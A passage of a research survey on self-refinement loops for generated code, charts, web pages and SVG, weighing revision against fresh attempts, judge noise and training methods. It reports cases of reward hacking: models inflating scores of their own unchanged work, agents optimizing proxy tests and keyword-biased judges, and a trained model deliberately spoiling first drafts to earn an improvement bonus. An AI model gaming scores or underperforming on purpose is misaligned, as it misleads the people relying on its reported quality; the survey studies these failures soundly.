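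Models don't always praise their latest work, either, as GPT-5.2 showed when it marked down its own revisions of the Design2Code pages.

### When the score rises and the work does not improve

In 2024, two studies followed self-refinement over several rounds and compared the model's scores with human ones. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, had models refine their own translations for up to ten rounds and kept a revision only if the model's own score for it was higher. They defined self-bias as the average amount by which a model overrates its own output:

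bias = average of (model's score − true score)

The scores range from −25, for a translation with many serious errors, to 0 for a perfect one. A graduate student rated samples of Yoruba-to-English translations from before the first round and after the tenth. GPT-4's bias rose from 8.1 to 14.6 and Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6, but the translations did not measurably improve.

One sentence was about mice that had recovered from diabetes. GPT-4's first draft reversed this and described healthy rats that had become diabetic. Over two revisions, it changed "at this point" to "presently" and "without diabetes" to "non-diabetic", but kept the error. The human score stayed at −11, while the score GPT-4 gave itself rose from −11 to a perfect 0.

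Some of this growth comes from the selection rule, since a revision that the model happens to overrate is more likely to be kept. The revisions did become more fluent by an automatic measure, but the translations did not become more accurate. A chart could go wrong in the same way if each round of revision improved its layout but left the wrong data in place.

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) tested self-refinement on 23 college application essays. One copy of a model scored and criticized each essay, another copy edited it, and they repeated this five times. Three people rated each version, and nobody saw two versions of the same essay. With GPT-3.5, the critic's scores rose well above the human scores, which had fallen by the last round. The human and model scores both kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. GPT-4 also overrated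 its essays, but the human scores for its later versions were rising.

The most useful result for designing a loop is that the gap between model and human scores was clear when the writer and critic saw the same number of earlier rounds. The gap became statistically insignificant when they saw different numbers, even if one of them saw more history than before. When Pan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 score each essay alone, without the earlier drafts and comments, its scores also stayed close to the human ones. The shared history seems to have led both copies of the model to misread the scoring guide in the same way.

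More recent work shows the problem in other kinds of loop. In an earlier study included in *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), agents repeatedly optimized code against a quick test that stood in for the real task. The test score improved without any gain on the real task in 73.8% of GPU code optimizations and 46.8% of optimizations on a set of algorithm problems. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports a cruder case, in which an optimizer exploited the weight a judge gave to certain keywords. It rewrote a prompt so that every explanation began with boilerplate full of those words, which raised the score but added no useful content.

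Self-critique can also push images towards a style that the critic's prompt favours. *UniEvo-VL* (2026) describes an image model that improves through its own critiques. Some of the model's images have muted colours and plain, pale backgrounds, which the researchers think may come from a feedback prompt that asks for realism. This style scored higher on human-preference benchmarks, so it isn't clearly a fault, but the researchers warn that small biases in a prompt could accumulate. Similarly, a chart critic prompted to favour a "clean" design might lead the generator to delete labels that readers need.

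### Using a separate critic

Giving the critic a fresh context is the easiest remedy, and the essay study supports it. However, the copy of GPT-3.5 that scored essays without seeing their history was never used to guide revisions. Its scores might have become less reliable if the writer had started revising in response to them.

A fresh copy of the generator has the same weaknesses in perception and knowledge, whereas a different model may not. In the TikZ study, Qwen gained more from Gemini's criticism than from its own, but Gemini is also the stronger model, so this shows the value of a better critic and not of independence alone. A different critic didn't help in Sun and colleagues' test, where GPT-6.1 Sol repaired 95% of the faulty pages by itself and 55% when it followed Gemini 4 Argon's findings.

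Koyama and colleagues combined the scores of several judges, which reduced the favoritism while maintaining performance. Since related models can favor each other, the judges should come from different families. But a panel would not have helped with the Gray–Scott animation if every judge had been told to look for conserved energy.

### Using numerical checks

That animation needed a better rule. *PhysCodeBench* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reads positions and velocities directly from a 3D physics simulator and applies different checks to different systems. For collisions, total momentum must stay constant to within 5%. For fluids and soft bodies, which lose energy, the energy must keep falling, the final state must be stable, and objects must not pass through one another.

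Experts also wrote 436 specific tests. One, for example, was that a ball's first bounce should reach between 60% and 95% of the height it fell from. The experts worked from the written instructions without seeing any code, so a generator's misreading of those instructions could not influence the tests. The experts' own simulations passed 98.6% of the tests, and simulations written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, passed 23.8%.

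A 32-billion-parameter model that Xie and colleagues had trained on the task passed more of the physical tests (28.9%) than Claude but scored slightly lower on visual quality (18.2 against 18.9 out of 50). The visual score measured smooth motion and how well the video matched the request, so a vision-language model might have ranked the two models differently.

Xie and colleagues used these checks only for scoring, but Song and colleagues provide evidence that such checks can also guide repairs. Their program compared files with the expert's specification, and its report led to better repairs than a self-check for all four models tested, by 0.018 to 0.038 on the same scale. For layout, Li and Shi similarly found that measurements from the browser guided repairs better than a vision model's comments on screenshots.

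A numerical check needs access to the numbers and someone who knows the right rule. Shende and Camburn turned to video partly because they couldn't reliably extract data from complex simulations, such as electromagnetic ones that store their fields in unusual formats. They suggest combining visual and numerical checks where the data is available. Numerical checks are often easy for a bar chart, since a program can read the bar heights from the plotting library and compare them with the table.

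### Using human spot checks

People can test whether a critic is reliable on a sample, without reviewing everything it approves. For *WebVR* (2026), which tests models on recreating web pages from videos, five design experts compared pairs of pages in 50 cases. On average, the judges tested agreed with the experts 79.3% of the time when they saw only video and 76.7% when they saw only code. Judges that saw both did best. The difference between video and code is small for 50 cases, but the check also showed that a judge that reads only code can give a high score to a page that renders blank.

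The sample has to be large enough to rule out a high failure rate. If a person had checked all seven of Shende and Camburn's animations and found every one correct, the true failure rate could still have been as high as about 35%, at the 95% confidence level. With 50 animations, all correct, the limit would be about 6%.

A judge also has to be checked on a sample that wasn't used to adjust it. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, the developers adjusted their judge until it matched 80% of the human labels for 15 directories of code. On the full set of 54 repositories, the same judge matched 51.9%.

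## Whether revision is worth its cost

A round of revision takes at least one more model call and often three or four, because the system may need to criticize the picture, find the fault in the code, rewrite the program and score the result. The same tokens could instead be used for fresh attempts at the original request, one of which might beat the revised draft. An equal-budget baseline tests this by giving the fresh attempts as much computation as the revision. Many of the gains described so far come from comparing a revised program with a single first draft. These comparisons show that extra computation helped, but revision may not have been the best use of it.

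### Repairs against fresh programs in 2023

Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) established the standard objection to self-repair in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* by comparing it with generating new programs on the same budget. They had a model write several programs for each problem. When a program failed its unit tests, the model explained the error and wrote a repair. Repairs counted as programs, so ten first programs with one repair each used as much of the budget as 20 fresh programs. A problem counted as solved if any program passed.

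The models tested were Code Llama 13B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all long superseded. On 300 APPS problems, which range from beginner exercises to competition problems, GPT-4 solved 5% more problems when it wrote ten programs and repaired each once than when it wrote 20 fresh programs. When it wrote two programs and repaired each ten times, it solved 3% fewer than with 22 fresh ones. With few programs in total, self-repair gained little or nothing. A larger and more varied set of first programs helped more than extra repairs, probably because it was more likely to include one that was nearly right.

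This way of counting slightly favours repair because it treats an explanation and the repair that follows as a single program, so Olausson and colleagues also counted tokens. The overall pattern was the same, although repair looked somewhat less useful when the model worked on one program at a time.

They suggest that repair has trouble beating fresh attempts because both succeed on the same problems. A model that can easily fix a program can often write a correct one on a second try. Suppose that a fresh attempt has a chance q of solving a problem the first draft got wrong, and that one repair costs as much as c fresh attempts. If the tests reveal which programs are right, repair is the better purchase only if its own chance of success, r, satisfies

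r > 1 − (1 − q)ᶜ

If a fresh attempt succeeds 10% of the time (q = 10%), a repair that costs the same must succeed more than 10% of the time to be worthwhile, and one that costs five times as much must succeed more than 41% of the time.

Better feedback made repairs much more likely to pass. On HumanEval, 9.1% of Code Llama's repairs passed when it explained its own errors, 20.1% when GPT-3.5 explained them, and 39.3% when GPT-4 did. With a stronger model's feedback, repair beat both self-repair and fresh attempts at every budget tested. However, the budgets were measured in programs or tokens rather than money, and GPT-4's tokens cost more than those of a small model that runs on a home computer.

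Human feedback helped even GPT-4. Sixteen people, nearly all graduate students, explained what was wrong with 40 of its failed programs. GPT-4's repairs then passed 52.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% when it worked from its own explanations. On a quick reading, 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations were clearly wrong, compared with 7 of the 80 that people wrote. The participants started with GPT-4's explanations, and nobody measured their time, so this result is about the quality of the feedback and doesn't show that people can provide it quickly.

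### Repetitions in 2026

*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) separates the value of feedback from the value of another try. Small coding models had up to eight retries on each of 378 short Python problems. In one condition, the model received only the original request again. In another, it received its failed program and a notice that the program was wrong. In a third, it also received the test output.

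Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B solved 56.6% of the problems at the first attempt. Retries with test output raised this to 68.8%, but plain retries reached 74.9% with half the tokens. The notice without test output also gave 68.8%. When the prompt included the failed program, between a third and two-thirds of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% of plain retries. Verma calls this anchoring. It lowered scores less for models with better first drafts, and at 7 billion parameters the methods performed about equally.

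Google DeepMind researchers found a similar problem in larger models. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) compared independent solutions with chains of revisions on competitive programming problems. Independent solutions did better for Gemini 2.5 Flash and two smaller models. Adding 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code left Gemini's accuracy unchanged, so longer prompts were not the cause. The revisions were too much alike, and in one chain Gemini 2.5 Pro returned the same program three times. The gap might be smaller at equal numbers of tokens, because the comparison used equal numbers of solutions and the models reasoned much less before each revision.

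*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) is more favourable to revision. Over five attempts on HumanEval, Llama 3.3 70B solved 93.3% of problems by repairing its programs and 90.9% by writing fresh ones. Llama 4 Scout also did better with repair (89.6% against 86.0%), Qwen3 32B did equally well with both, and Llama 3.1 8B did better with fresh attempts (79.9% against 76.8%). The repairs used the most probable output while the fresh attempts used more random sampling, so feedback was not the only difference.

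Arimbur also concludes that repair always used fewer tokens, but the two methods had different stopping rules. Repair stopped as soon as a program passed, while the fresh attempts always ran to five, even when the first was right. Llama 70B failed only 28 of the 164 problems at first. If its fresh attempts had succeeded about as often and stopped at the first success, they would have needed at most about 78,000 tokens, compared with 112,000 for repair. By the same calculation, fresh attempts would also have used fewer tokens than repair for the other three models.

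The best recent evidence for revision comes from problems with a graded score. In *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a budget of 600,000 tokens, or about four dollars, for each of 40 programming-contest problems that have no known best solution. Programs were scored on five public test cases, and hidden cases decided the final result. When the model wrote every program from scratch, it produced 96 programs per problem and earned a rating of 1426. Short chains, each with a fresh program and up to five revisions, produced only 54 programs per problem but earned a rating of 1560. A single long chain of revisions reached 1458, so much of the gain depended on starting over regularly.

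The lead of revised programs over fresh ones fell to 78 points with GPT-5.2 and to 25 points, which could be chance, with Gemini 3 Flash. On ten newer contests, Sonnet's fresh programs did slightly better than its revised ones. The feedback was also unusually good, listing scores, run times and error messages for individual cases. When the model saw only the number of valid cases and the total score, its next revision fully repaired 36% of partly failing programs, compared with 52% when it had the detailed feedback.

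For coding agents, which decide for themselves when to revise, the value of revision depends on the token budget. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents running on models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 up to 100 million tokens to work on open-ended problems. Several agents at first improved faster per token than independent attempts would have, but all eventually fell below that rate. On one packing puzzle, three parallel sessions beat both a single long session and ten short ones with the same total budget.

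Restarting too early wastes work. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) replayed recorded runs of coding agents under token limits and compared letting them continue with restarting those that seemed likely to fail. Continuing solved more tasks with fewer tokens in 216 of 224 settings. A restarted agent has to explore the code again, which takes hardly any work for a short plotting script.

### Three rounds of criticism on web pages

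All of those tasks come with tests or scores, which most web-page requests lack. Sansford's study, published in April, measures the cost of visual criticism for such requests, using 600 that real users typed into WebDev Arena, a site where people compare web pages written by different models. The requests have no reference images.

In each round, Claude Sonnet 4.5 critiques the page from a screenshot. The generator then uses the code and the critique to list recommended changes and rewrites the page. A vision-language judge that takes no part in the critique gives the page four ratings from 1 to 10 and averages them. It uses the screenshot to rate how well the page meets the request and how good it looks, and the code alone to rate how well the code meets the request and how well it is written.

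The generators were DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small open model, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5. Only Sonnet criticized its own pages.

| Generator | First draft | After 1 round | After 3 rounds | Highest-scoring version | Tokens, first draft → 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distill-Qwen-14B | 5.24 | 5.56 (+6.2%) | 5.69 (+8.7%) | 6.17 (+17.8%) | 2,571 → 45,808 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.44 | 7.71 (+3.6%) | 7.86 (+5.7%) | 8.16 (+9.8%) | 6,753 → 124,599 |
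| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.58 | 7.96 (+4.9%) | 8.05 (+6.1%) | 8.40 (+10.8%) | 6,446 → 131,550 |

The small model improved by 8.7% over three rounds, using about 18 times the tokens of its first draft. Sonnet improved by 6.1%, using about 20 times the tokens. Most of the improvement came in the first round, which used nearly as many tokens as five more drafts. Later rounds used more tokens and brought smaller gains. Sonnet's third round used about 51,000 tokens and raised its average score by 0.03 points.

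At the price Xu and colleagues report for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a first draft would cost about 4 cents and the page after three rounds about 90 cents. These estimates are very rough because input and output tokens have different prices. The extra cost would hardly matter to a developer who wants one good landing page, but it would matter to a service that generates a million pages.

Sansford also told the small model to improve its page without any criticism. This gained 1.5% using 7,209 tokens, compared with 6.2% using 15,067 tokens after one round with the critic. Most of the first-round gain therefore seems to come from the critique. But the critic was a much stronger model than the generator, the same arrangement that helped Code Llama in 2023. The study has no such control for Sonnet, so the instruction alone might account for some of Sonnet's gain from criticizing itself.

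For the small model, the two screenshot ratings accounted for nearly all the gain, and code quality fell by 3.2%. For Sonnet and Haiku, code quality rose by 6% to 7%, and about two-thirds of the overall gain came from the two ratings not based on the screenshot. Sonnet's rating for how well the visible page met the request rose only 2.2%, from 8.11 to 8.29. The loop may have improved functions that a screenshot doesn't show, or the judge may have rated longer code higher.

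Sonnet could also have written the pages itself. Its first drafts scored 7.58 and used 6,446 tokens, while the small model's pages scored only 5.69 after three rounds and 45,808 tokens. Haiku's pages scored higher than Sonnet's first drafts after one round, but used almost six times as many tokens.

### Why the headline gain is larger

The abstract of Sansford's paper reports an improvement of up to 17.8%, twice what the small model gained by its third round. The larger figure comes from keeping the version of each page that the judge scored highest, out of the first draft and three revisions. The paper then reports those same scores as its result.

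A judge's score is partly noise. If it scored the same page twice, it might give 7.2 once and 6.8 the next time. Write the score of version i as

sᵢ = q + eᵢ

where q is the true quality, here the same for all four versions, and eᵢ is independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. Then

expected highest score = q + 1.03σ

If a judge scores four pages that all deserve a 7, and its scores have a standard deviation of half a point, the highest score will average about 7.5. That looks like a 7% gain, even though the pages are equally good.

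The highest-scoring versions beat the third-round versions by 0.30 to 0.48 points. By a rough calculation that allows for the average improvement between rounds, judging noise of 0.4 to 0.6 points would produce a gap of that size by itself. Sansford doesn't report how much the judge's scores vary when it rates the same page twice. Some of the gap is probably real, because revisions differ in quality and keeping the best version protects a page from a bad last round. The third-round figures avoid the problem because they include every page's last version, good or bad.

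For 86% of requests, Sonnet's highest-scoring version came after the first draft, which Sansford presents as evidence for the loop. But selection alone would produce a figure of 75% if all four versions were equally good and the scores were pure noise, and a higher one if any top scores tied, because the procedure gives ties to the later version.

The token count for the chosen versions has a related flaw. For the small model it is 23,662, about half the total for three rounds, apparently because it excludes tokens used after the winning version. But the system must produce and score every version before it can choose one.

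Sansford checked the judge on 200 pairs of pages for which people had a clear preference. The judge agreed with them in 69.5% of pairs, disagreed in 22% and gave equal scores in 8.5%. That agreement is high enough to detect an average difference over 600 requests, but it is weak evidence that the judge can pick the best of four versions of a single page. Successive versions of the same page are probably also harder to rank than pages by different models. Choosing the version with one set of scores and reporting its quality with another, preferably from people, would give a fairer estimate.

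### Comparing with fresh drafts

The study has no equal-budget baseline. Three rounds of revision use about as many tokens as 18 first drafts from the small model or 20 from Sonnet, and nobody knows whether the best of those drafts would have scored higher than the revised page. The results support the claim that the loop improves on a first draft, according to this judge, but they don't show that criticism is a better use of the tokens than trying again.

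How well fresh drafts would do depends on how much their quality varies. The best of 18 drafts is on average 1.8 standard deviations better than a typical one. If the true quality of the small model's drafts for a given request has a standard deviation of 0.25 points, a perfect judge choosing among 18 of them would match the third-round gain of 0.45. If the judge's scores had half a point of noise, the standard deviation would have to be about 0.4 points. Scoring 18 screenshots also uses tokens, so the same budget would buy fewer drafts.

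Fresh drafts, like revisions, need some way to pick the best one. With unit tests, one correct program in 20 is enough, because the tests identify it. With pictures, a person or a model has to choose, and a vision model that misses small faults may choose badly. The TikZ study shows how much good selection helps, since scores based on known correct drawings helped Gemini far more than its own criticism did.

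One study compares revision with fresh attempts on rendered output, using nearly the same number of tokens for each. *IntroSVG* (2026) trains a model to draw SVG images and to criticize and revise them. It measures quality with FID, a statistical measure of how much a set of generated images differs from a set of real ones, where lower is better. First drafts scored 29.76. The best of four fresh drawings scored 28.43 using about 8,500 tokens, and three revisions scored 26.18 using about 8,800. Revision improved FID more than twice as much, although the two methods had nearly the same score for aesthetic quality (4.89 against 4.85). The model was trained to use its own criticism, so the result may not carry over to ordinary models.

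METAL scored about four points higher than the best of five fresh chart drafts, but the budgets were not equal. Each METAL round needs several calls, so five rounds use more calls than five drafts. METAL's critics also had a reference image.

For small off-the-shelf models, visual revision can make the results worse while using more than three times as many tokens. *Evaluating Constrained Iterative Refinement for Scalable Vector Graphics Generation with Off-the-Shelf VLMs* (Perlman, Beetham and colleagues, 2026) tested two sizes of Qwen3.5 on SVG drawing. When the models drew from a written request, a single attempt used 1,400 tokens and rendered 83.7% of the time. Repeatedly rewriting the drawing after looking at the render used 4,800 tokens, and only 47.5% of the results rendered. Those that did render matched the request slightly less well than the single attempts.

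When the models copied an image, rewriting raised token use from 1,700 to 10,700. Among the drawings that rendered, the average visual difference from the original fell slightly, but the share that rendered dropped from 63.0% to 11.3%. Keeping the last version that rendered would limit that drop, but the extra tokens would still be used.

The number of calls can also understate token use. On a sample of 50 pages, Xiao and colleagues found that asking GPT-5.2 directly for a page took one call and about 2,500 tokens. LiveWorkspace took two calls and about 10,300 tokens to produce its first draft, before any repair. About three-quarters of LiveWorkspace's tokens were input tokens, which are usually cheaper, so the difference in price would be smaller than the difference in tokens.

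### Keeping part of the gain in one pass

If the critic's feedback often calls for similar improvements, a generator might learn to make them without that feedback. Sansford ran the full loop on 1,200 other requests, kept the highest-scoring version of each page, and fine-tuned the small model to write that page directly from the request. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

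The fine-tuned model scored 5.47, which is 4.4% higher than its original first drafts, and used almost the same number of tokens (2,583). This gain is about a quarter of the 17.8% achieved by three rounds of criticism. Code quality rose by 3.6%, whereas the critique loop had lowered it. The rating for how well the visible page met the request rose by only 2.9%, compared with 16.8% after three rounds. The model therefore seems to have learned general habits of layout and style more than how to spot what a particular page lacks.

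Running the loop on 1,200 pages for training would take about 55 million tokens at the rate measured on the test requests. After that, each page takes no more tokens than an ordinary draft, so training suits a service that writes many pages.

The judge that scored the fine-tuned model had also chosen its training examples, so some of the 4.4% gain may reflect that judge's preferences. Comparing this model with one trained on the best of several fresh drafts, chosen by the same judge, would show how much of the gain depends on the criticism.

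## Training models to correct their own visual output

Sansford fine-tuned a small model on pages that a critic had improved. The model's first drafts got better, but the training did not include revision. Several groups have since trained models to look at a render of their own code and repair it. Most started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model that slightly worsens working charts when it revises them without such training. Training can turn this small loss into a small gain, but it improves first drafts much more, so a study has to measure the two effects separately.

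### Why imitating corrections falls short

The simplest approach is to fine-tune the model to reproduce good corrections of faulty drafts. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kumar and colleagues described two ways this fails on text tasks. The mistakes in the examples differ from the model's own, so the model learns to fix mistakes it doesn't make. It may also learn to give its best answer first and then hardly change it. Their alternative, SCoRe, has the model practise correcting its own drafts and rewards it for the results.

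Both problems seem to occur with charts. To build MM-ReCoder, published in April, Tang and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 160,000 charts paired with the code that draws them. The low-level ChartMimic score of the model's first drafts rose from 56.2 to 79.1. But when asked to revise, the model repeated its first script 81.5% of the time, up from 10.9% before fine-tuning.

They then had the much larger Qwen3-VL-235B draft and revise charts, and kept about 7,000 examples in which the revision scored at least two points higher than the draft. Fine-tuning on these examples cut repetition to 2.3%. Although every example showed a successful correction, the fine-tuned model's revisions lowered the scores of charts that had already rendered by an average of 0.54 points, compared with 0.36 before any training. The score for first drafts also fell, to 75.2, which Tang and colleagues attribute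 to the larger model's code being less accurate than the original code.

Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is Improving*, found much the same when they trained a model to place text on a background picture, as on a poster. Their system, the Visual Feedback Layout Model (VFLM), writes SVG code, processes the rendered image and either revises the code or stops. They first trained it to imitate about 8,000 sequences of drafts and corrections written by a stronger model, excluding the faulty first drafts from what it had to reproduce so that it would learn only the corrections. Even so, revision at this stage raised text accuracy only from 0.791 to 0.798 on a scale from 0 to 1. This measure compares the words a text-recognition program reads from the picture with the words requested.

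Imitation is still useful because it teaches the model the format of a revision and gets it to try one. Most of the systems that improved further used reinforcement learning.

### Learning from group comparisons

In reinforcement learning, the model tries a task, a program or another model scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Most of these systems use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same task. Let R₁ to R_G be the rewards for a group of G attempts. The advantage of attempt i is

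Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose a model writes four versions of a chart, which score 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.11, so the advantages are roughly −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3. Training makes the model more likely to write the last two versions and less likely to write the first two. The method needs only a way to score attempts, not a correct program to imitate.

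The method needs attempts that differ in quality. If all four attempts receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the chart. The advantage also applies to the whole attempt, so when an attempt consists of a draft and a revision, a high reward makes both more probable, even if the draft was excellent and the revision made it slightly worse.

### How MM-ReCoder learned to revise

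Tang and colleagues dealt with this problem by training in two stages. In the first, the model writes one draft of a chart, sees the render or the error message, and produces eight different revisions of that draft. The model is trained only on the revisions. Since all eight start from the same draft, any difference in reward comes from the revision. The model keeps writing new drafts as training proceeds, so the drafts improve and become harder to correct.

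In the second stage, the model writes eight separate drafts and revises each one. Training adjusts how the model writes both the drafts and the revisions, but the reward depends only on the revisions. The two stages took 134 hours on 160 GPUs, 32 of which ran the model that judged the charts.

The reward has three parts. The smallest is for following the required format, in which the model reasons before it writes code. The rule-based part is ChartMimic's low-level score. For the model-based part, Qwen2.5-VL-72B compares the rendered chart with the original and scores its chart type, layout, text, data, style and clarity.

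The last two parts catch different faults. Tang and colleagues tested mixtures of the two on models trained to write a single draft. Without the model-based part, GPT-4o rated the charts 78.6 (the high-level score). Giving that part a weight of 0.1 raised the rating to 83.7, and larger weights made little difference. Without the rule-based part, the low-level score fell to 78.2, compared with about 84 for the mixtures. A judge that only looks at the picture evidently misses some wrong text and colours, while the rules miss overlapping text.

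### Earning the reward without correcting anything

A simpler alternative to the two-stage method is to train both turns together and reward the final chart. Tang and colleagues tried this and several other variants, using only the rule-based and format rewards to save time. The scores below are low-level. The last three columns show the average change on charts that rendered both times, the shares of charts that improved and got worse, and how often the revision repeated the draft.

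| Training | First draft → revision | Change on rendered charts | Improved / worse | Repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both turns together | 81.8 → 83.9 | +0.21 | 3.4% / 2.6% | 46.9% |
| Both turns, bonus for improving | 66.7 → 84.3 | +10.11 | 87.5% / 2.3% | 0.3% |
| Both turns, bonus and reward for the draft | 85.0 → 85.5 | −0.03 | 2.2% / 2.2% | 55.6% |
| Half single drafts, half revisions of a shared draft | 82.7 → 83.4 | +0.05 | 2.7% / 1.6% | 63.0% |
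| Revisions of a shared draft only | 79.8 → 82.6 | +0.72 | 14.4% / 8.4% | 16.8% |
| Shared draft, then both turns | 83.7 → 86.0 | +0.55 | 12.1% / 8.2% | 21.6% |

When both turns were trained together from the start, the model repeated its first script nearly half the time. Repeating it was the safer choice under the reward, because after the imitation stage the model's revisions made working charts worse on average.

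A bonus for improving on the first draft stopped the repetition, but the model learned to write very bad first drafts that it could easily improve. Only 64.5% of those drafts rendered, compared with 91.8% without the bonus. Rewarding the quality of the first draft as well removed the incentive to spoil it, but the model went back to repeating its first draft. Adding both rewards to the second stage of the two-stage method had a similar effect, with 81.1% of revisions repeating the draft.

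The model that spoiled its drafts still produced final charts that scored 84.3, slightly higher than those of the model trained without the bonus. Final scores alone would not have shown the problem, and measuring only the gain from revision would have made this model look like by far the best reviser. A large gain can mean that a model is good at revising or that its first drafts are worse than they need to be. Distinguishing the two requires comparing the revised work with that of a model trained to get it right the first time.

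### How much of the gain comes from revision

The final version of MM-ReCoder, trained with all three rewards, improved 7.3% of the charts that had already rendered and made 4.5% worse. The average low-level score rose by 0.30 points and GPT-4o's average rating by 0.89. About 88% of the charts kept exactly the same low-level score, although the model repeated its code in only 2.2% of cases, so most revisions changed the code without changing anything that this score measures.

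Further rounds helped less and less. The third version of a chart improved on the second in 3.8% of cases, the fourth on the third in 2.6%, and the fifth on the fourth in 2.4%. By the fifth version, the average change on rendered charts was slightly negative (−0.12). It is perhaps surprising that the model could use more than one round, since it was trained on only one revision per chart.

Tang and colleagues also trained a version to write a single draft, from the same starting point and with no practice at revision during reinforcement learning. It provides the comparison that the gain from revision lacks:

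| Model | Render success rate | Low-level score | GPT-4o's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, first draft | 71.5% | 56.2 | 49.6 |
| Trained for a single draft | 95.0% | 84.3 | 83.7 |
| MM-ReCoder, first draft | 92.5% | 83.5 | 81.2 |
| MM-ReCoder, one revision | 96.5% | 84.8 | 84.7 |
| MM-ReCoder, three revisions | 97.5% | 86.5 | 84.9 |

Training the original model to write a single draft raised its low-level score by 28.1 points, while MM-ReCoder with one revision gained 28.6. Almost all of MM-ReCoder's gain was therefore available without revision. Revision improved its drafts by 1.3 points, but those drafts were slightly worse than the single-draft model's, so it finished only 0.5 points ahead.

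With three revisions, MM-ReCoder's lead over the single-draft model grows to 2.2 points, though this may come from fixing scripts that crashed. If crashed scripts score zero, as ChartMimic specifies, the charts that rendered averaged about 88.7 for both models, so the whole lead could come from charts that would otherwise have crashed. But the rescued charts may be harder and pull the average down, in which case revision improved the other charts more than this calculation suggests. Nobody has compared three revisions with four fresh drafts from the single-draft model, which would use a similar number of attempts.

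VFLM shows the same pattern in text accuracy. Guo and colleagues trained a second model on the same source data, again with imitation and reinforcement learning, to produce one layout without revising it.

| Test set | VFLM, first draft | VFLM, final layout | Trained for a single layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextLayout | 0.907 | 0.938 | 0.924 |
| Crello | 0.877 | 0.926 | 0.909 |
| DesignerIntention | 0.942 | 0.966 | 0.959 |

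Revision raised VFLM's accuracy by 0.025 to 0.048, but its final layouts scored only 0.007 to 0.016 higher than the single-layout model's. Rewarding only the final layout does little to train a model to get the first one right, so some of the revisions may fix faults that a single-layout model would have avoided.

Revision did more to improve text placement. One measure scores how busy the background is behind the text, with lower scores better because text is easier to read on a plain background. On TextLayout, VFLM's final layouts scored 11.9, compared with 15.5 for its first drafts and 17.1 for the single-layout model, and the order was much the same on the other two sets. This measure was not part of the reward. In one example, the model identified that the title "Merry Christmas" was too large and overlapped the outline of a castle, and it corrected both problems in the next version.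 These results are fairly good evidence that looking at the render taught the model something that training on single layouts did not.

On web pages, first drafts again account for most of the improvement. In *VisRefiner*, Deng, Yao and Zhang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to repair pages copied from screenshots, and scored the results by averaging five measures of resemblance. On Design2Code, training raised the first-draft score from 85.4 to 88.6, and one revision raised it to 89.3. On the hard pages, training raised the first-draft score from 76.7 to 85.6, and revision raised it to 86.3. On their own test set, training raised it from 87.5 to 92.0, and revision raised it to 92.5.

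The training examples all showed revisions, so the better first drafts are a side effect. MM-ReCoder's first drafts also improved, from 75.2 to 79.8, in the shared-draft stage, although training adjusted only the revisions. A model that has learned which code moves an element on the screen can presumably use that knowledge when writing a first draft.

The extra rounds did not add much for VisRefiner either. It scored 92.5 after one revision, 92.9 after three and 92.6 after five. Picking the best version of each page up to the fifth round gave 94.2. Software could make some of these choices during use, since this task provides a target screenshot, but 94.2 is an upper limit because it assumes every choice is correct.

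### Different rewards, judges and critics

*ReLook* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses small language models that cannot see images to generate web pages, so the vision model Qwen2.5-VL-72B looks at three screenshots of each page and writes the feedback. The same vision model supplies the reward. A page that fails to render receives no reward, which prevents the generator from being rewarded for code that only looks plausible. *IntroSVG*, the SVG system that did better with three revisions than with four fresh drawings, does not use GRPO.

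| System | What earns the reward | Judge in training | Critic at use | Gain from revision alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-ReCoder | Final chart | Rules and Qwen2.5-VL-72B | The model itself | +0.30 points on rendered charts |
| VisRefiner | Improvement on the previous render | CLIP similarity | The model itself | +0.5 to +0.7 points |
| VFLM | Final layout | A trained 3B reward model and text checks | The model itself | +0.025 to +0.048 in text accuracy |
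| IntroSVG | Preferred first drafts | GPT-4o | The model itself | FID 29.8 → 26.2 over three revisions (lower is better) |
| ReLook | Average score of all versions | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Separate model, optional | Not measured separately |

VisRefiner rewards improvement, the kind of reward that led the MM-ReCoder variant to spoil its first drafts. Deng and colleagues give a revision one point if it resembles the target more than the previous version did, plus the fraction of the remaining gap that it closed. Raising the similarity from 0.80 to 0.85, for example, closes a quarter of the gap and scores 1.25. This reward does not encourage spoiled drafts, because the system writes each draft beforehand and training adjusts only the revisions, as in MM-ReCoder's first stage. The danger seems to come from rewarding improvement while also training the model to write the draft it improves.

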